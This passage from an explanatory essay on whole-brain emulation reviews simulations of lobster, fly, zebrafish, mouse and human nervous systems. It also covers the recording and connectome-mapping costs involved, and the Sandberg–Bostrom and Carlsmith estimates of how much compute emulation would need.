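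So a modeller who adjusts a circuit until it produces the right rhythm has probably found one of many solutions, and has no reason to think it is the animal's. Two circuits that normally behave alike can respond differently to a disturbance such as a drug or an injury. Later research has studied these alternative solutions directly. *Training deep neural density estimators to identify mechanistic models of neural dynamics* (2020) presents a method for finding the whole set of parameter values that fit the data, and applies it to a crab model with 31 parameters. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* (2025) started from 100 versions of the circuit with similar output and compared how well each withstood changes to its parameters.

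The same result can also encourage modellers who only want a circuit that works, because they can choose from hundreds of thousands of settings. Lobsters probably differ from one another in these values too, yet all of them can digest their food. But nearly 98% of the combinations failed, so values picked at random would rarely work.

### Two models of the fruit fly

The fruit fly's brain is several hundred times larger than the worm's nervous system. A connectome of an adult fly's brain, published in 2024, contains more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synaptic connections. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) built a simulation from this map in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*. The simulation used very simple neurons and did surprisingly well, given the worm results.

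Each of its 127,400 neurons follows the same two equations:

dv/dt = (g − (v − V_rest)) / T

dg/dt = −g / τ

Here v is the neuron's voltage and g is the input it has recently received. Without input, v drifts back to its resting value, V_rest (−52 millivolts), over a time set by T (about 20 milliseconds). The input g fades faster, over a time set by τ (5 milliseconds). If v reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and resets. Each of its synapses then adds 0.275 millivolts to the downstream neuron's g, or subtracts that amount if the firing neuron is inhibitory. The 0.275 was the only number the team left free to adjust. Everything else came from the map, from software that predicts which chemical each neuron releases, or from earlier experiments.

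To test the model, the researchers activated its sugar-sensing neurons and watched a motor neuron called MN9, which helps extend the fly's feeding tube. MN9 fired in every run. When they randomly shuffled the connection strengths, it fired in only one of 100 runs, so the model's success depended on the real wiring. The model also identified all ten neuron types that earlier experiments had linked to the sugar response, and correctly predicted that eight of them could trigger feeding movements by themselves.

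They next used light to activate 106 types of neuron in living flies and checked whether the feeding tube moved. The model had predicted movement for 11 types, and 10 of them produced it. It had predicted no movement for the other 95 and was wrong about four, so it was right about 101 of the 106, or 95%. But most of the types did not cause movement, so predicting "no movement" every time would have been right 87% of the time. It is more impressive that the model found 10 of the 14 types that do cause movement, with only one false alarm.

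Of the 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues could check, 91% agreed with experiments. Excluding the screen of 106 types, where many of the negative results were easy to predict, lowers the figure to 84%. Some of the correct predictions were new. Earlier work had suggested that one class of taste neuron attracts flies to salt, but the model predicted that activating it would suppress feeding, and it did. The model also correctly predicted that a group of touch neurons in the antennae would barely activate a particular grooming neuron, despite having 78 synapses onto it.

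The model did badly on some inhibitory neurons because its neurons are silent until something stimulates them, and inhibiting a silent neuron has no effect. It also missed the role of a neuron that seems to work through neuropeptides, a kind of signal that the worm's map also left out. The model has no hormones, no internal state such as hunger and no direct electrical connections between neurons. Shiu and colleagues warn that its absolute firing rates are unlikely to be right.

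The tests also covered only a small part of the brain. Even the strongest sugar signal activated 455 of the 127,400 neurons. Feeding and grooming are fairly direct responses to a stimulus, with signals passing from senses to muscles through a modest number of cells. The model's 84% result is little evidence of how it would do on courtship, learning or navigation, which depend more on internal state.

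Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, took another approach to the missing numbers. They modelled the part of the visual system that detects motion, with 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. They took the wiring from the map and assumed that neurons of the same type behave alike. This left 734 unknown values, whereas a model without the map would have had well over a million. Most of the 734 were the strength of a single synapse for each pair of connected types.

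The researchers set the unknown values by training the network to detect motion in video clips, much as engineers train an AI system. They used no recordings of neural activity in training, so that they could save the existing recordings for testing. They trained 50 versions of the network and compared the ten best with results from 26 earlier studies. Biologists already knew whether each of 32 cell types responds more to light or to dark, and the typical prediction across the ten versions was correct for all 32. The networks also identified the two families of cells that detect the direction of motion.

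Both the real wiring and the training were necessary to predict neural activity well. With the real wiring but random values for the unknown parameters, the network still got light and dark right but did poorly on the direction of motion. When Lappalainen and colleagues trained a network with only a coarse map, showing which cell types connect but not which individual cells, it predicted neural activity poorly.

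As with the lobster, good performance did not guarantee the right mechanism. In a real fly, one type of cell, T4c, responds to upward motion. Some of the 50 trained networks reproduced this, while in others T4c preferred downward motion or had no preference. The average errors of these three groups on the motion task were only about 1% apart. Keeping only the networks with the right T4c response also gave the right responses in two other types of cell, so a few well-chosen measurements can rule out many wrong models.

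Neither model comes close to reproducing a whole fly, but both weaken the first premise in one respect. Using the wiring, a crude model of a neuron, and either one adjustable number or a sensible training task, researchers predicted much about circuits that had taken other scientists years of experiments to work out. Researchers also still lack a broad set of measurements of how the fly's neurons affect one another, which they now have for the worm. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* (2024) says researchers will need experiments that disturb neurons to find out how well signals spread across the fly's brain.

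### The virtual flies of 2026

In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems showed a video of a simulated fly in a virtual world. Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes research on brain emulation, says the company's chief executive then seemed to confirm on social media that it had uploaded a fruit fly. The claim drew millions of views. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly in a simulated body* reports that Eon had connected a model of more than 125,000 neurons to a fly's body in a physics simulator. Shiu, who led the work on the 2024 brain model, had already joined the company.

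Eon Systems' technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), claimed less than the publicity did. It calls the fly "very much a work-in-progress" and a first step towards showing how a brain model could control a body. According to Startbase, the virtual fly could groom, feed and search for food, but its body could not yet escape from a looming object, even though the object activated the relevant neurons in the brain model.

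Viewers can't tell from a video like this how much of the behaviour comes from the brain model. Most of the circuits that move a fly's legs are in its nerve cord, which the 2024 map does not include, so other software has to turn the simulated brain's output into steps. Futurism says Eon used a virtual body called NeuroMechFly. Schons notes that this body walks and grooms with the help of control methods that engineers designed with biology in mind. The body could walk convincingly even if the simulated brain contributed little more than a signal to start or turn.

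Futurism also reported that the underlying brain model predicts motor behaviour with 95% accuracy. That figure matches the score on the screen of 106 neuron types, where always answering "no" would have scored 87%. The score does not measure how accurately the virtual fly behaves.

Carboncopies responded by asking for careful definitions and agreed criteria of success. This was reasonable, since the company and its audience may have meant different things by "upload". The question came up again within months. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced a complete wiring diagram of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, from a project led by the Janelia Research Campus. The diagram has more than 166,000 neurons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*, and hobbyists quickly connected it to video games.

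The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault enjoyed these demonstrations, but wrote in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) that "we have not uploaded flies". Most of those whose source he could find did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. The creator of the demonstration in his title, in which a fly appears to play a rhythm game, had said that it was overtrained on a single song and didn't work on others. It also made little use of what the fly could see.

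The male map is still an advance because it includes the nerve cord that Eon's brain model lacked. Researchers can now try to trace a signal from the eye to the leg without inserting their own controller in between.

### Forecasting activity in a young zebrafish

Zebrafish larvae have about 100,000 neurons and are transparent, so researchers can watch most of the brain at once through a microscope. Schons estimates that the best recordings cover about 80% of a larva's neurons, compared with 50% for the worm and 1% for the fruit fly. The larva also hunts, flees and learns from experience, which makes its behavior more interesting to predict than a worm's.

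This coverage allows a different kind of test, the Zebrafish Activity Prediction Benchmark (ZAPBench). It uses a recording of more than 70,000 neurons in a larva responding to various tasks. A model receives a stretch of past activity and must forecast what the neurons will do next. The benchmark's creators have tried some methods that treat each neuron's activity as a series of numbers and others that forecast the three-dimensional video directly. Because every team works from the same data, a team can't choose the behaviour that makes its own model look good, as it can with a demonstration video.

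A network could forecast a brain's activity well without learning which neurons cause which others to fire, because the activity often continues or repeats. In the terms of this debate, such a network would be a simulation, not an emulation. For this reason, Zanichelli and colleagues argue that tests should also include behaviour in a body and responses to deliberate disturbances. The recordings are also much slower than the spikes they are meant to capture, so even a perfect forecasting score would leave the finer timing untested.

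The larva's advantage will grow when researchers finish mapping its brain's wiring. Anyone can then check whether knowing the connections improves the forecasts, and by how much. Some groups have already built models that start from behaviour. One of these, simZFish, combines a simple neural network with a virtual eye and body to reproduce the larva's response to what it sees, and its builders have run it in a robot that swims in real water.

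### A microprocessor as a test subject

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tried to find out whether perfect measurements would let neuroscientists understand what they had measured. They used the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip that ran early Apple and Atari machines. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip, traced its 3,510 transistors and built a simulation that could play the original games. Jonas and Kording treated the chip as a brain and three of the games as its behaviours.

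They then applied standard methods from neuroscience. They removed one transistor at a time, as a biologist might destroy a piece of brain tissue. A little under half of the removals made no difference, and a little under half stopped every game. The rest affected only some games, because those transistors carried out basic operations that one game needed and another didn't. A careless reader of the data might have mistaken them for "Donkey Kong transistors". The researchers also found transistors whose activity tracked the brightness of the screen, although these had no special role in making the picture. Other methods detected real features, such as the chip's clock signal, but produced nothing close to an engineer's account of how the chip works.

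One objection is that a chip is a bad stand-in for a brain. A chip runs on a single clock and does roughly one thing at a time, and one broken transistor can stop it. A brain has many neurons doing similar jobs and usually keeps working after losing a few. Methods that look for patterns across large populations of neurons may therefore work better on brains than they did on the chip.

Critics can also object to the experiments, because a good biologist would start by giving the chip simple, controlled inputs rather than Donkey Kong, then form a hypothesis about one component and design the next experiment to test it. The fly researchers worked this way, starting with sugar and one motor neuron, and they learned a lot. But the chip study had advantages that no biologist has, including a complete map and noise-free recordings of every part. Its failure is a good reason not to expect an explanation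 just from running standard analyses on large amounts of data, even if it doesn't discredit neuroscience as a whole.

The chip in the study was simulated perfectly from the start, so the study doesn't support the claim that brains are too complicated to simulate, though people sometimes cite it as evidence for that. Every transistor follows nearly the same simple rule, so the wiring was almost all the enthusiasts needed to run the chip. They didn't have to explain how it played a game, which illustrates Robin Hanson's distinction between emulating a system and understanding it. The worm has far fewer parts but is harder to run, because its neurons follow different rules from one another and nobody has measured most of those rules.

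### How far the premise holds

As of 2026 nobody has reproduced the whole nervous system of any animal, and the skeptics are right about that. In his Asimov Press essay *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons argues that an emulation must include the wiring, the hormones and other cells that influence neurons, accurate neural activity, and how connections change with experience. No existing model has all of these. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, nobody has even recorded every spike from more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once.

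But the premise is that evolved systems resist simulation *even when scientists know their parts*, and scientists have never really had that knowledge of the worm. They have had its wiring for forty years, but the first broad measurements of how its neurons affect one another came out only in 2023. *CeDNe* (2025) lists the other data that now exist, including which genes each neuron uses and which neuropeptides can act on which cells. It also says that researchers had lacked a scalable way to combine all this with the wiring in one working model, and offers software to do so. "Forty years of failure" therefore exaggerates how long anyone has been able to make a serious attempt.

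Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on the goals of brain emulation. Slow progress is weaker evidence of a fundamental obstacle when so few people are working on the problem.

A skeptic can reasonably reply that each time researchers filled one gap in their understanding of the worm, they found another. Besides the wiring, they needed the strengths and signs of the connections, then the signals that travel outside synapses and the changes that come with the animal's internal state. Paul Allen's "complexity brake" predicts this pattern, and nobody knows how many more layers remain. The best evidence against the skeptic is that the fly models left out most of these layers and still made mostly correct predictions about the circuits they were tested on, though those circuits may have been unusually easy to model.

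A direct test of the first premise is now feasible in the worm. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend collecting wiring, activity and molecular data from the same individual animals, then finding out which details a model needs. If a worm model built from such data could predict the effects of disturbances that were not in its data, the difficulty would have been mostly one of measurement. If it failed even with every known part measured, the first premise would have much stronger support than it has today.

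## Mouse and human brains: computing power, measurement and cost

The second premise is that the brain is at least as hard to simulate as the smaller systems researchers have already tried. Judged by size, it is much harder. Zanichelli and colleagues put the adult mouse brain at 63 to 70 million neurons, roughly 500 times as many as a fruit fly's, and a human brain has about 86 billion. Greater size might only require bigger computers, which engineers keep building. The premise matters more if mammalian brains are also hard to simulate for reasons that more computing power can't fix.

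### The Blue Brain and Human Brain Projects

The neuroscientist Henry Markram founded the Blue Brain Project in Lausanne, Switzerland, in 2005. He planned to simulate a small piece of rat cortex (the brain's outer layer) in great biological detail and then scale up. In a 2009 talk he said it would be possible to build a human brain within ten years. He then led the bid for the Human Brain Project, which began in 2013 with European Union backing and a planned budget of about €1 billion over a decade. Its headline goal was to simulate the whole human brain.

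Neither project got near that goal. Blue Brain's first large model, from 2015, had about 31,000 neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues describe its most significant recent model, from 2024, which has 4.2 million neurons and 14.2 billion synapses. It represents part of the rat's somatosensory cortex, which handles touch.

To build it, the team placed cell bodies of 60 types at the densities reported in experiments. They gave the cells branching shapes copied from real cells and adjusted the ion channels until each cell fired like those in laboratory recordings. Nobody had a map of the wiring, so the software added a candidate synapse wherever one cell's axon passed close enough to another's dendrite. It then deleted synapses until their density matched measurements from real tissue.

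The finished model's spontaneous activity resembled that of living animals. When the team imitated a whisker movement by injecting current into the neurons that feed signals to the cortex, the response followed much the same millisecond-by-millisecond course as in an animal. But Zanichelli and colleagues point out that the model represents a part of the somatosensory cortex outside the whisker area, and that some other tests used stimuli suited to the visual cortex. The team had to check the model against whatever data existed, even when it came from other parts of the brain.

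The wiring is a bigger problem. Two neurons can pass close together without connecting, yet the method assumes that closeness mainly determines where synapses form. The neuroscientist Yves Frégnac criticised it for relying on a "bootstrap" logic. Realistic activity can't show that the guessed connections are right, because many different circuits can produce similar activity, as with the lobster's stomach rhythm.

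The argument over the Human Brain Project was much more public. In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter threatening to boycott it. They complained that its management lacked transparency and that its approach was too narrow, particularly after its leaders dropped research on cognition from the core programme. Many also thought biologists knew too few of the necessary facts to try simulating a whole brain yet. A mediation report largely supported the criticisms, and the project changed its leadership and priorities. It ended in 2023 after spending around €600 million. Its main legacy was a set of brain atlases and a shared computing platform.

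Skeptics can fairly count Markram's ten-year forecast as a failure. The project as a whole is weaker evidence for their view, because it had stopped treating whole-brain simulation as its main aim years before its funding ended. But the critics were right that a bigger computer would not supply the missing biological knowledge.

### A mouse cortex and a human-sized network

In November 2025 a team from several Japanese institutions and the Allen Institute, co-founded by Paul Allen of the "complexity brake" argument, presented a simulation of the entire mouse cortex. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic* reports that the simulation has nearly ten million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 connected regions. It ran on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer that can perform more than 400 quadrillion operations a second. The Allen Institute supplied the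 biological data from its database of cell types and its atlas of connections in the mouse brain.

That atlas shows which regions send fibres to which others, but it doesn't record every synapse between individual cells. The largest piece of mouse brain mapped in that detail is one cubic millimetre of visual cortex, which contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Nearly all of the model's individual connections must therefore be estimates that nobody can check against a map. The model also has fewer than 3,000 synapses per neuron, compared with more than 4,000 in the mapped cubic millimetre.

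Anton Arkhipov, who worked on the simulation at the Allen Institute, called it "a technical milestone" and said it gave him confidence that much larger models were achievable. That is a more careful claim than "wildly realistic". Running the model shows that the software and the machine can handle its size, but not that it behaves like a mouse's cortex, which existing recordings could test only in part. The cortex also holds only about one in eight of a mouse's neurons, and most of the rest are in the cerebellum. Six months later, in an article about the state of the field, the Allen Institute still described mouse models as covering "certain brain regions", and its example was a column of visual cortex with 230,000 neurons.

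Researchers have also run networks with as many neurons as a human brain. In his Asimov Press essay, Schons describes a 2024 simulation at Fudan University in China, which used 14,000 graphics processors and simple model neurons. It took ten hours to simulate about five minutes of brain activity, which is 1/120th of real speed. The team estimated the wiring from an MRI scan of one of the researchers, but the scan was far too coarse to show single cells. They gave each neuron only about 600 synapses, which Schons puts at a fifth to a tenth of the real number.

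*Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem*, from The Brighter Side of News, reports that the Fudan network reproduced some features of a resting brain's activity and responded to visual input. But its builders had measured almost none of its trillions of connections. Its neuron count is closer to a human brain's than the fly models' counts are to a fly's, but it is less like the brain it models in almost every other respect.

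### Memory and communication between chips

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate what it would take to run a mouse brain in real time if each neuron were a fairly simple model, with at most five sections that each have their own voltage. One neuron would need 0.3 to 4 million FLOP/s (floating-point operations, or single arithmetic steps, per second) and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. For 70 million neurons, that gives:

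computation: 70 million × 0.3 to 4 million ≈ 0.02 to 0.3 quadrillion FLOP/s

memory: 70 million × 15 to 30 kilobytes ≈ 1 to 2 terabytes

One Nvidia Blackwell Ultra, a top-end graphics chip from 2025, is fast enough to do the arithmetic for a model of a mouse brain. But it has only 288 gigabytes of memory, so holding the model would take four to eight chips. If human neurons needed no more memory than mouse neurons, a model of a human brain would take roughly 4,500 to 9,000.

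Splitting a simulated brain between chips also requires fast communication between them. When a model neuron fires, the computer has to pass the signal to thousands of others, many on different chips, quickly enough for the simulation to run at its intended speed. Slow links between chips can limit that speed by leaving processors waiting for signals. Zanichelli and colleagues give no figure for the link speed required, partly because it depends on which neurons connect to which, and nobody has a complete map of those connections for a mammal.

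These estimates assume simple neurons. Fugaku's full capacity is about 40 billion operations a second for each neuron in the mouse cortex model, at least ten thousand times the range above. If a faithful emulation needed very detailed neurons, or models of the molecules inside them, processing power could become the main obstacle again. For the models most groups are trying to build, though, a well-funded laboratory could provide the hardware at mouse scale, and a large data centre could provide it at human scale.

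### What nobody can record

*State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a short summary of the findings of Zanichelli and colleagues, identifies the need for more and better experimental data as the main barrier to better models, ahead of hardware and algorithms. Recordings are incomplete even for the worm, and far more so for mammals.

Every method of recording neurons sacrifices either coverage or precise timing. The method with the widest coverage records up to a million neurons across the top of a mouse's cortex, or a little over 1% of the neurons in its brain. However, it takes only two readings a second, while some mouse neurons fire 50 or more times a second. It also detects calcium, which lingers in a neuron after each spike, so spikes in quick succession blur together. A newer method measures voltage directly and takes 400 readings a second, fast enough to detect single spikes, but in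 the mouse cortex it has recorded only about 300 neurons at a time. Electrodes can time spikes to the millisecond, but only in up to a few thousand neurons.

The largest of these recordings require the mouse's head to stay still, which rules out much of what a mouse normally does. A microscope light enough for the animal to carry covers about 1,000 neurons. Chemical signals are even harder to track. Biologists have identified 500 to 850 peptides in the mouse brain, but have sensors for only a small portion of the substances that modulate its neurons. In people, researchers can record single neurons only in medical settings and from tiny patches of brain.

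Zanichelli and colleagues doubt that better instruments will close this gap soon. They expect physical constraints to keep whole-brain, single-neuron recording in mammals "extremely challenging for the foreseeable future". Mapping the wiring doesn't face the same constraints, because a laboratory can preserve a dead brain and spend years slicing and photographing it. Researchers have to record activity as it happens, in a living animal.

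They therefore propose that researchers use complete datasets on small animals to learn how a neuron's structure predicts its behaviour, then use that relationship to fill in what they can't record in a mouse. This is a sensible plan, but nobody has shown that structure predicts behaviour well enough, and the worm's wiring map alone predicted it badly. Nor has anyone shown that a rule learned in flies or fish would hold in mammals.

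One advantage of mice over flies is that biologists have characterised the electrical properties of neurons in the mouse cortex fairly well, while such measurements are hard to make in flies and still scarce.

Carboncopies sees the bottleneck somewhat differently. It thinks maps of brain structure have improved so much that data collection alone no longer holds the field back, and that the main challenge now is to build working models from the data and validate them. It agrees that detailed recordings from living brains remain hard to get, so the disagreement is mostly about what to work on next. Researchers still need those recordings for validation, because they can't validate much with a wiring map alone.

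The second premise is therefore right about copying a mammalian brain, at least in comparison with worms and flies. A mouse's brain is much larger than theirs, and instruments miss far more of its activity.

### The price of a mouse connectome

Wiring maps are the part of the problem where costs have fallen furthest. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British medical research charity, estimated what a complete mouse connectome would require. Schons summarises its figures:

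- imaging with 20 electron microscopes, running continuously for about five years, at a cost of $200–300 million
- about 500 petabytes of images
- human proofreading at a cost of $7–21 billion
- up to 17 years of work in total

At least 95% of the money would go on proofreading. Software can trace a neuron through a stack of images, but it sometimes cuts one neuron into pieces or joins two together, and people have to find and correct these mistakes. In the mapped cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, people had corrected just over 1,700 axons by January 2025.

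Schons now thinks researchers could map the whole mouse brain in about five years for $100 million. That is less than the Wellcome Trust's estimate for the imaging alone, so both the imaging and the proofreading would have to become much cheaper. He bases the claim on three advances:

1. *Expansion microscopy.* Researchers soak the tissue in a polymer that swells it to as much as 20 times its normal size, so that they can trace neurons with light microscopes instead of electron microscopes.
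2. *Protein barcodes.* E11 Bio, a non-profit research organisation, makes neurons produce different combinations of proteins. Antibodies then stain the neurons in different colours, which helps software to tell which fragments belong together.
3. *Automated tracing.* PATHFINDER, an AI tool from Google Research, allows proofreading at about 67,200 cubic microns of tissue an hour.

All three work, but on small samples. E11 Bio demonstrated its barcodes on about 10 million cubic microns (a hundredth of a cubic millimetre) of mouse hippocampus, in tissue expanded only fivefold. The whole mouse brain is more than 40,000 times larger than that sample. Another team expanded mouse cortex about sixteenfold and traced its neurons densely, in a sample a tenth the size of E11 Bio's. At that team's imaging speed, a whole brain would take about 65 microscopes five years. Zanichelli and colleagues say that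 fast imaging, high expansion and barcodes still have to be combined.

At the PATHFINDER rate of 67,200 cubic microns an hour, proofreading a whole mouse brain of about 440 cubic millimetres would take some 6.5 million hours. About 150 proofreading stations could finish in five years if they ran nonstop. But if each hour needed a paid person, even a wage of $15 an hour would use up nearly all of the $100 million. The claim therefore depends on barcodes and better software removing most of the remaining human work.

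Estimates of the cost per neuron of mapping a mouse brain, which has 70 million neurons, vary widely. One comes from a Harvard-led project with a $33 million budget to map and proofread 10 cubic millimetres of mouse hippocampus.

| Basis of the estimate | Whole mouse brain | Per neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Wellcome Trust, 2023 | $7.2–21.3 billion | $100–300 |
| Harvard-led project's budget, scaled up by volume | about $1.5 billion | about $20 |
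| Schons's claim | $100 million | about $1.40 |

According to Zanichelli and colleagues, recent work on zebrafish larvae cost roughly $100 per neuron, which fits the low end of the Wellcome range. The cost would have to fall by a further factor of about 70 to reach Schons's figure. The project's own summary seems unclear about how much of that fall to expect. It lists a first mouse connectome among projects costing $100 million or more, but a chart in the same document gives budgets of $1 billion for the mouse and $100 billion for a human.

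Even at the higher price, a mouse connectome would cost about as much as the European Union and its partners once planned to spend on the Human Brain Project, and it would still be only a wiring map. The summary lists an attempt to emulate the mouse brain in its tier of $1 billion or more, and an attempt to emulate the human brain at more than $10 billion.

### Digital twins of human brains

Some groups want to model a particular living person's brain, which rules out slicing it up. A 2026 review in *Nature Reviews Electrical Engineering*, led by Ruohan Zhang, examines how close they are. The University of Warwick's *How close are we to building a digital copy* summarises it. Like the immune modellers, Zhang and her co-authors reserve the term "digital twin" for a continually updated model of one individual. They propose ranking such models on a "measurement-defined emulation scale", which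 depends much more on how finely, completely and often researchers can measure the brain than on how many neurons the model has.

By that standard, the Fudan simulation ranks lower than one would expect from its 86 billion neurons. The review treats current systems as partial twins and recommends combining imperfect sources. Electron microscopy would provide full detail for small samples, and statistics about cell types and circuits would cover larger areas. MRI would supply the individual's overall anatomy, but most of the twin's fine detail would come from other people's brains.

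In practice researchers use the term more loosely. The Brighter Side of News' *Digital brain twins link aging and dementia with environmental conditions* describes a study with digital twins of 6,986 people. Each twin has 90 brain regions, and the researchers adjusted it until its simulated scan resembled the person's real one. Personalised models matched the scans 12% better on average than group models. They may be useful for studying dementia, but each region represents a huge number of neurons, and the models aren't meant to contain anyone's memories.

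Stanford University's Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute announced a more ambitious project on 2 November 2026. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that the team plans to collect about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people over five years and train an AI model on it. Private donors are funding the project, but Stanford hasn't disclosed the amount. Nine days later, Chan's *University launches project to develop predictive models of the brain* (2026) reported that the team was still waiting for ethics approval to recruit participants.

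The project uses two kinds of scanner to offset the limitations of each. A powerful MRI machine locates activity to within about a millimetre, but it measures blood oxygen and flow, which change slowly. A wearable helmet detects the magnetic fields of active neurons with millisecond timing, but it locates their sources poorly. Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) sets out the hypothesis that a model that must match both kinds of data and people's behaviour will show finer detail than either scanner can. The institute expects the result to be comparable to recordings from inside the skull.

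The Transmitter reports that questions remain about whether the project is feasible and how useful it would be to science. If the hypothesis means detail at the level of neurons, there is good reason to doubt it. A cubic millimetre of human cortex contains thousands of neurons, and many different firing patterns among them would produce the same scan. Training can make a model produce one of those patterns, but the scans can't show that it is the right one. Zanichelli and colleagues gave non-invasive methods little space in their report because these methods don't provide the detail that emulation requires.

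The team could test the hypothesis by comparing the model's predictions with electrode recordings from patients. It already plans to compare the model with simpler ones, a test that many "virtual cell" models failed. Even if the Stanford model fails as an emulation, it could still help doctors predict how a brain will respond to treatment.

A related approach has produced good predictions in mice, where researchers can record directly from neurons. *AI models of the brain could serve as ‘digital twins’ in research* (Bai, 2025) describes an AI model of the mouse visual cortex that predicts how neurons will respond to images.

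### Data and understanding since 2011

David Linden contrasts exponential growth in data with linear growth in understanding, and these figures can be used to test the claim about data. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that recording capacity, counting both the number of neurons and how often instruments sample them, has risen about a hundredfold since 2008, doubling roughly every two and a half years. Other estimates are lower. The Allen Institute estimates a hundredfold increase in the number of neurons over 25 years, and the summary of the 2025 report gives a fivefold increase per decade since the 1980s. The cost of reconstructing a neuron fell from about $16,500 for the original worm map to about $100, halving about every five years.

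Linden was right that the growth is exponential, but on most of these measures it is slower than the growth in computing power that inspired Kurzweil. The figures describe what instruments can do, not how much data researchers have collected. Datasets that combine wiring and activity from the same animal remain very rare.

One rough measure of how well we understand a brain is how well models of it predict the results of new experiments. Models of the fly brain do well on parts of feeding and vision, but in 2026 the Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute still called it impossible to predict in detail how a human brain will respond to any given sight, task or treatment.

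Mesa (2026), in *Future of AI brain models sparks debate*, reports that several teams, including ones at Meta and Neuralink, have released or begun building large AI models trained on brain data. Neuroscientists disagree about whether such models will help to explain the brain, even if they predict its activity. If they don't, Linden's gap between data and insight will remain, and neuroscientists will have accurate models that are nearly as hard to interpret as the brain itself.

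Neuroscientists seem to have lacked data as well as the insight to use it, which Linden's contrast obscures. After a hundredfold improvement in recording, researchers can still observe only about 1% of a mouse's neurons, at two readings a second. Some of the slow progress in understanding the brain may reflect how little of it anyone has been able to observe.

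## How much biological detail matters for intelligence

A brain is harder to copy if the copy has to include more of its biological detail. The hardware estimates for mouse and human brains assumed fairly simple model neurons. With neurons that simple, a large data centre could run a model with as many neurons as a human brain, but no computer comes close to running one that follows every molecule. The argument about AGI also depends on how much of this detail contributes to intelligence and how much only matters for a faithful copy.

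### Levels of emulation

In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) set out eleven levels of detail for modeling a human brain. For most levels, they estimated the computing power needed to run the model in real time. They multiplied the number of things the model tracks by the arithmetic each needs per time step and by the number of steps per second. From level 4 down, each model also includes the details in the rows above it.

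| Level | What the model tracks | FLOP/s | Memory (terabytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Computational modules | High-level functions, as in classic AI | no estimate | no estimate |
| 2. Brain regions | 100,000 regions and the links between them | no estimate | 0.00003 |
| 3. Neuron populations | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 50 |
| 4. Spiking network | Each neuron's spikes and each synapse's state | 10¹⁸ | 8,000 |
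| 5. Electrophysiology | Voltages, currents and ion channels in small sections of each neuron | 10²² | 10,000 |
| 6. Metabolome | Concentrations of small molecules, including transmitters | 10²⁵ | 10⁶ |
| 7. Proteome | Concentrations of proteins, and gene activity | 10²⁶ | 10⁷ |
| 8. Protein complexes | The state of each type of complex | 10²⁷ | 10⁸ |
| 9. Distribution of complexes | Where in the cell the complexes are | 10³⁰ | 10⁹ |
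| 10. Single molecules | The position and motion of every molecule | 10⁴³ | 3 × 10¹⁴ |
| 11. Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules | no estimate | no estimate |

Sandberg and Bostrom call their figures "quite debatable". The inputs they list for a spiking network (10¹⁵ connections, 10 operations each, 1,000 steps a second) multiply to 10¹⁹, not the 10¹⁸ they give. But most of the gaps between levels are so large that a tenfold error makes little difference. Fugaku, the supercomputer that ran the mouse cortex model, can do about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. A spiking network would need 3 to 25 such machines, level 5 would need 25,000, and level 6 would need 25 million.

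A modeller can stop at one of these levels only if the finer details below it don't affect larger-scale behaviour, except in ways that a simple rule can summarise. Sandberg and Bostrom call this "scale separation". For example, a physicist can predict how a laser beam grows and fades without following each atom, but can't ignore the small eddies in a turbulent fluid, because they keep changing the large ones. Sandberg and Bostrom say whole brain emulation would be infeasible if the brain had no scale separation at any level.

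The report grew out of a 2007 workshop in Oxford, where participants in an informal poll generally favoured levels 4 to 6. Two thought a less detailed model might do, and two thought the first emulations might need elements of levels 8 and 9. The poll is weak evidence because the group was small and already took brain emulation seriously. It was also about emulation, which can mean preserving one person's memories and skills, whereas AGI doesn't have to reproduce a particular person. John Fiala, a participant, thought that capturing what is specific to an individual would need at least level 4.

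### Carlsmith's estimate

Carlsmith (2020) investigated how much computing power would be enough to do the brain's cognitive work by any method. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts for the report, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, which he wrote for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy.

He compares the problem to working out how many bricks a bridge needs when the only example is an old bridge across the same river. Counting its bricks gives a number that is enough, but a better design might use fewer. He considered four methods of counting:

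1. The *mechanistic method* adds up the arithmetic needed to model the brain's signalling closely enough to reproduce what the brain can do.
2. The *functional method* starts from a part of the brain whose job computers can already do, and scales up. The roboticist Hans Moravec put the retina at a billion calculations a second, which gave him 10¹⁴ for the whole brain.
3. The *limit method* uses physics. Erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, so a brain that runs on about 20 watts can do this at most around 10²² times a second.
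4. The *communication method* compares how fast brains and computers move information around internally. AI Impacts used it to get 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, a figure that Carlsmith did not check.

Carlsmith relied most on the mechanistic method. The retina may be a poor guide to the rest of the brain, and the physical limit only gives a ceiling. The simplest mechanistic estimate counts the spikes that arrive at synapses:

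synapses in the brain: 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵

× spikes arriving at each synapse per second: 0.1 to 1

= 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ arrivals per second

× FLOP per arrival: 1 to 100

= 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

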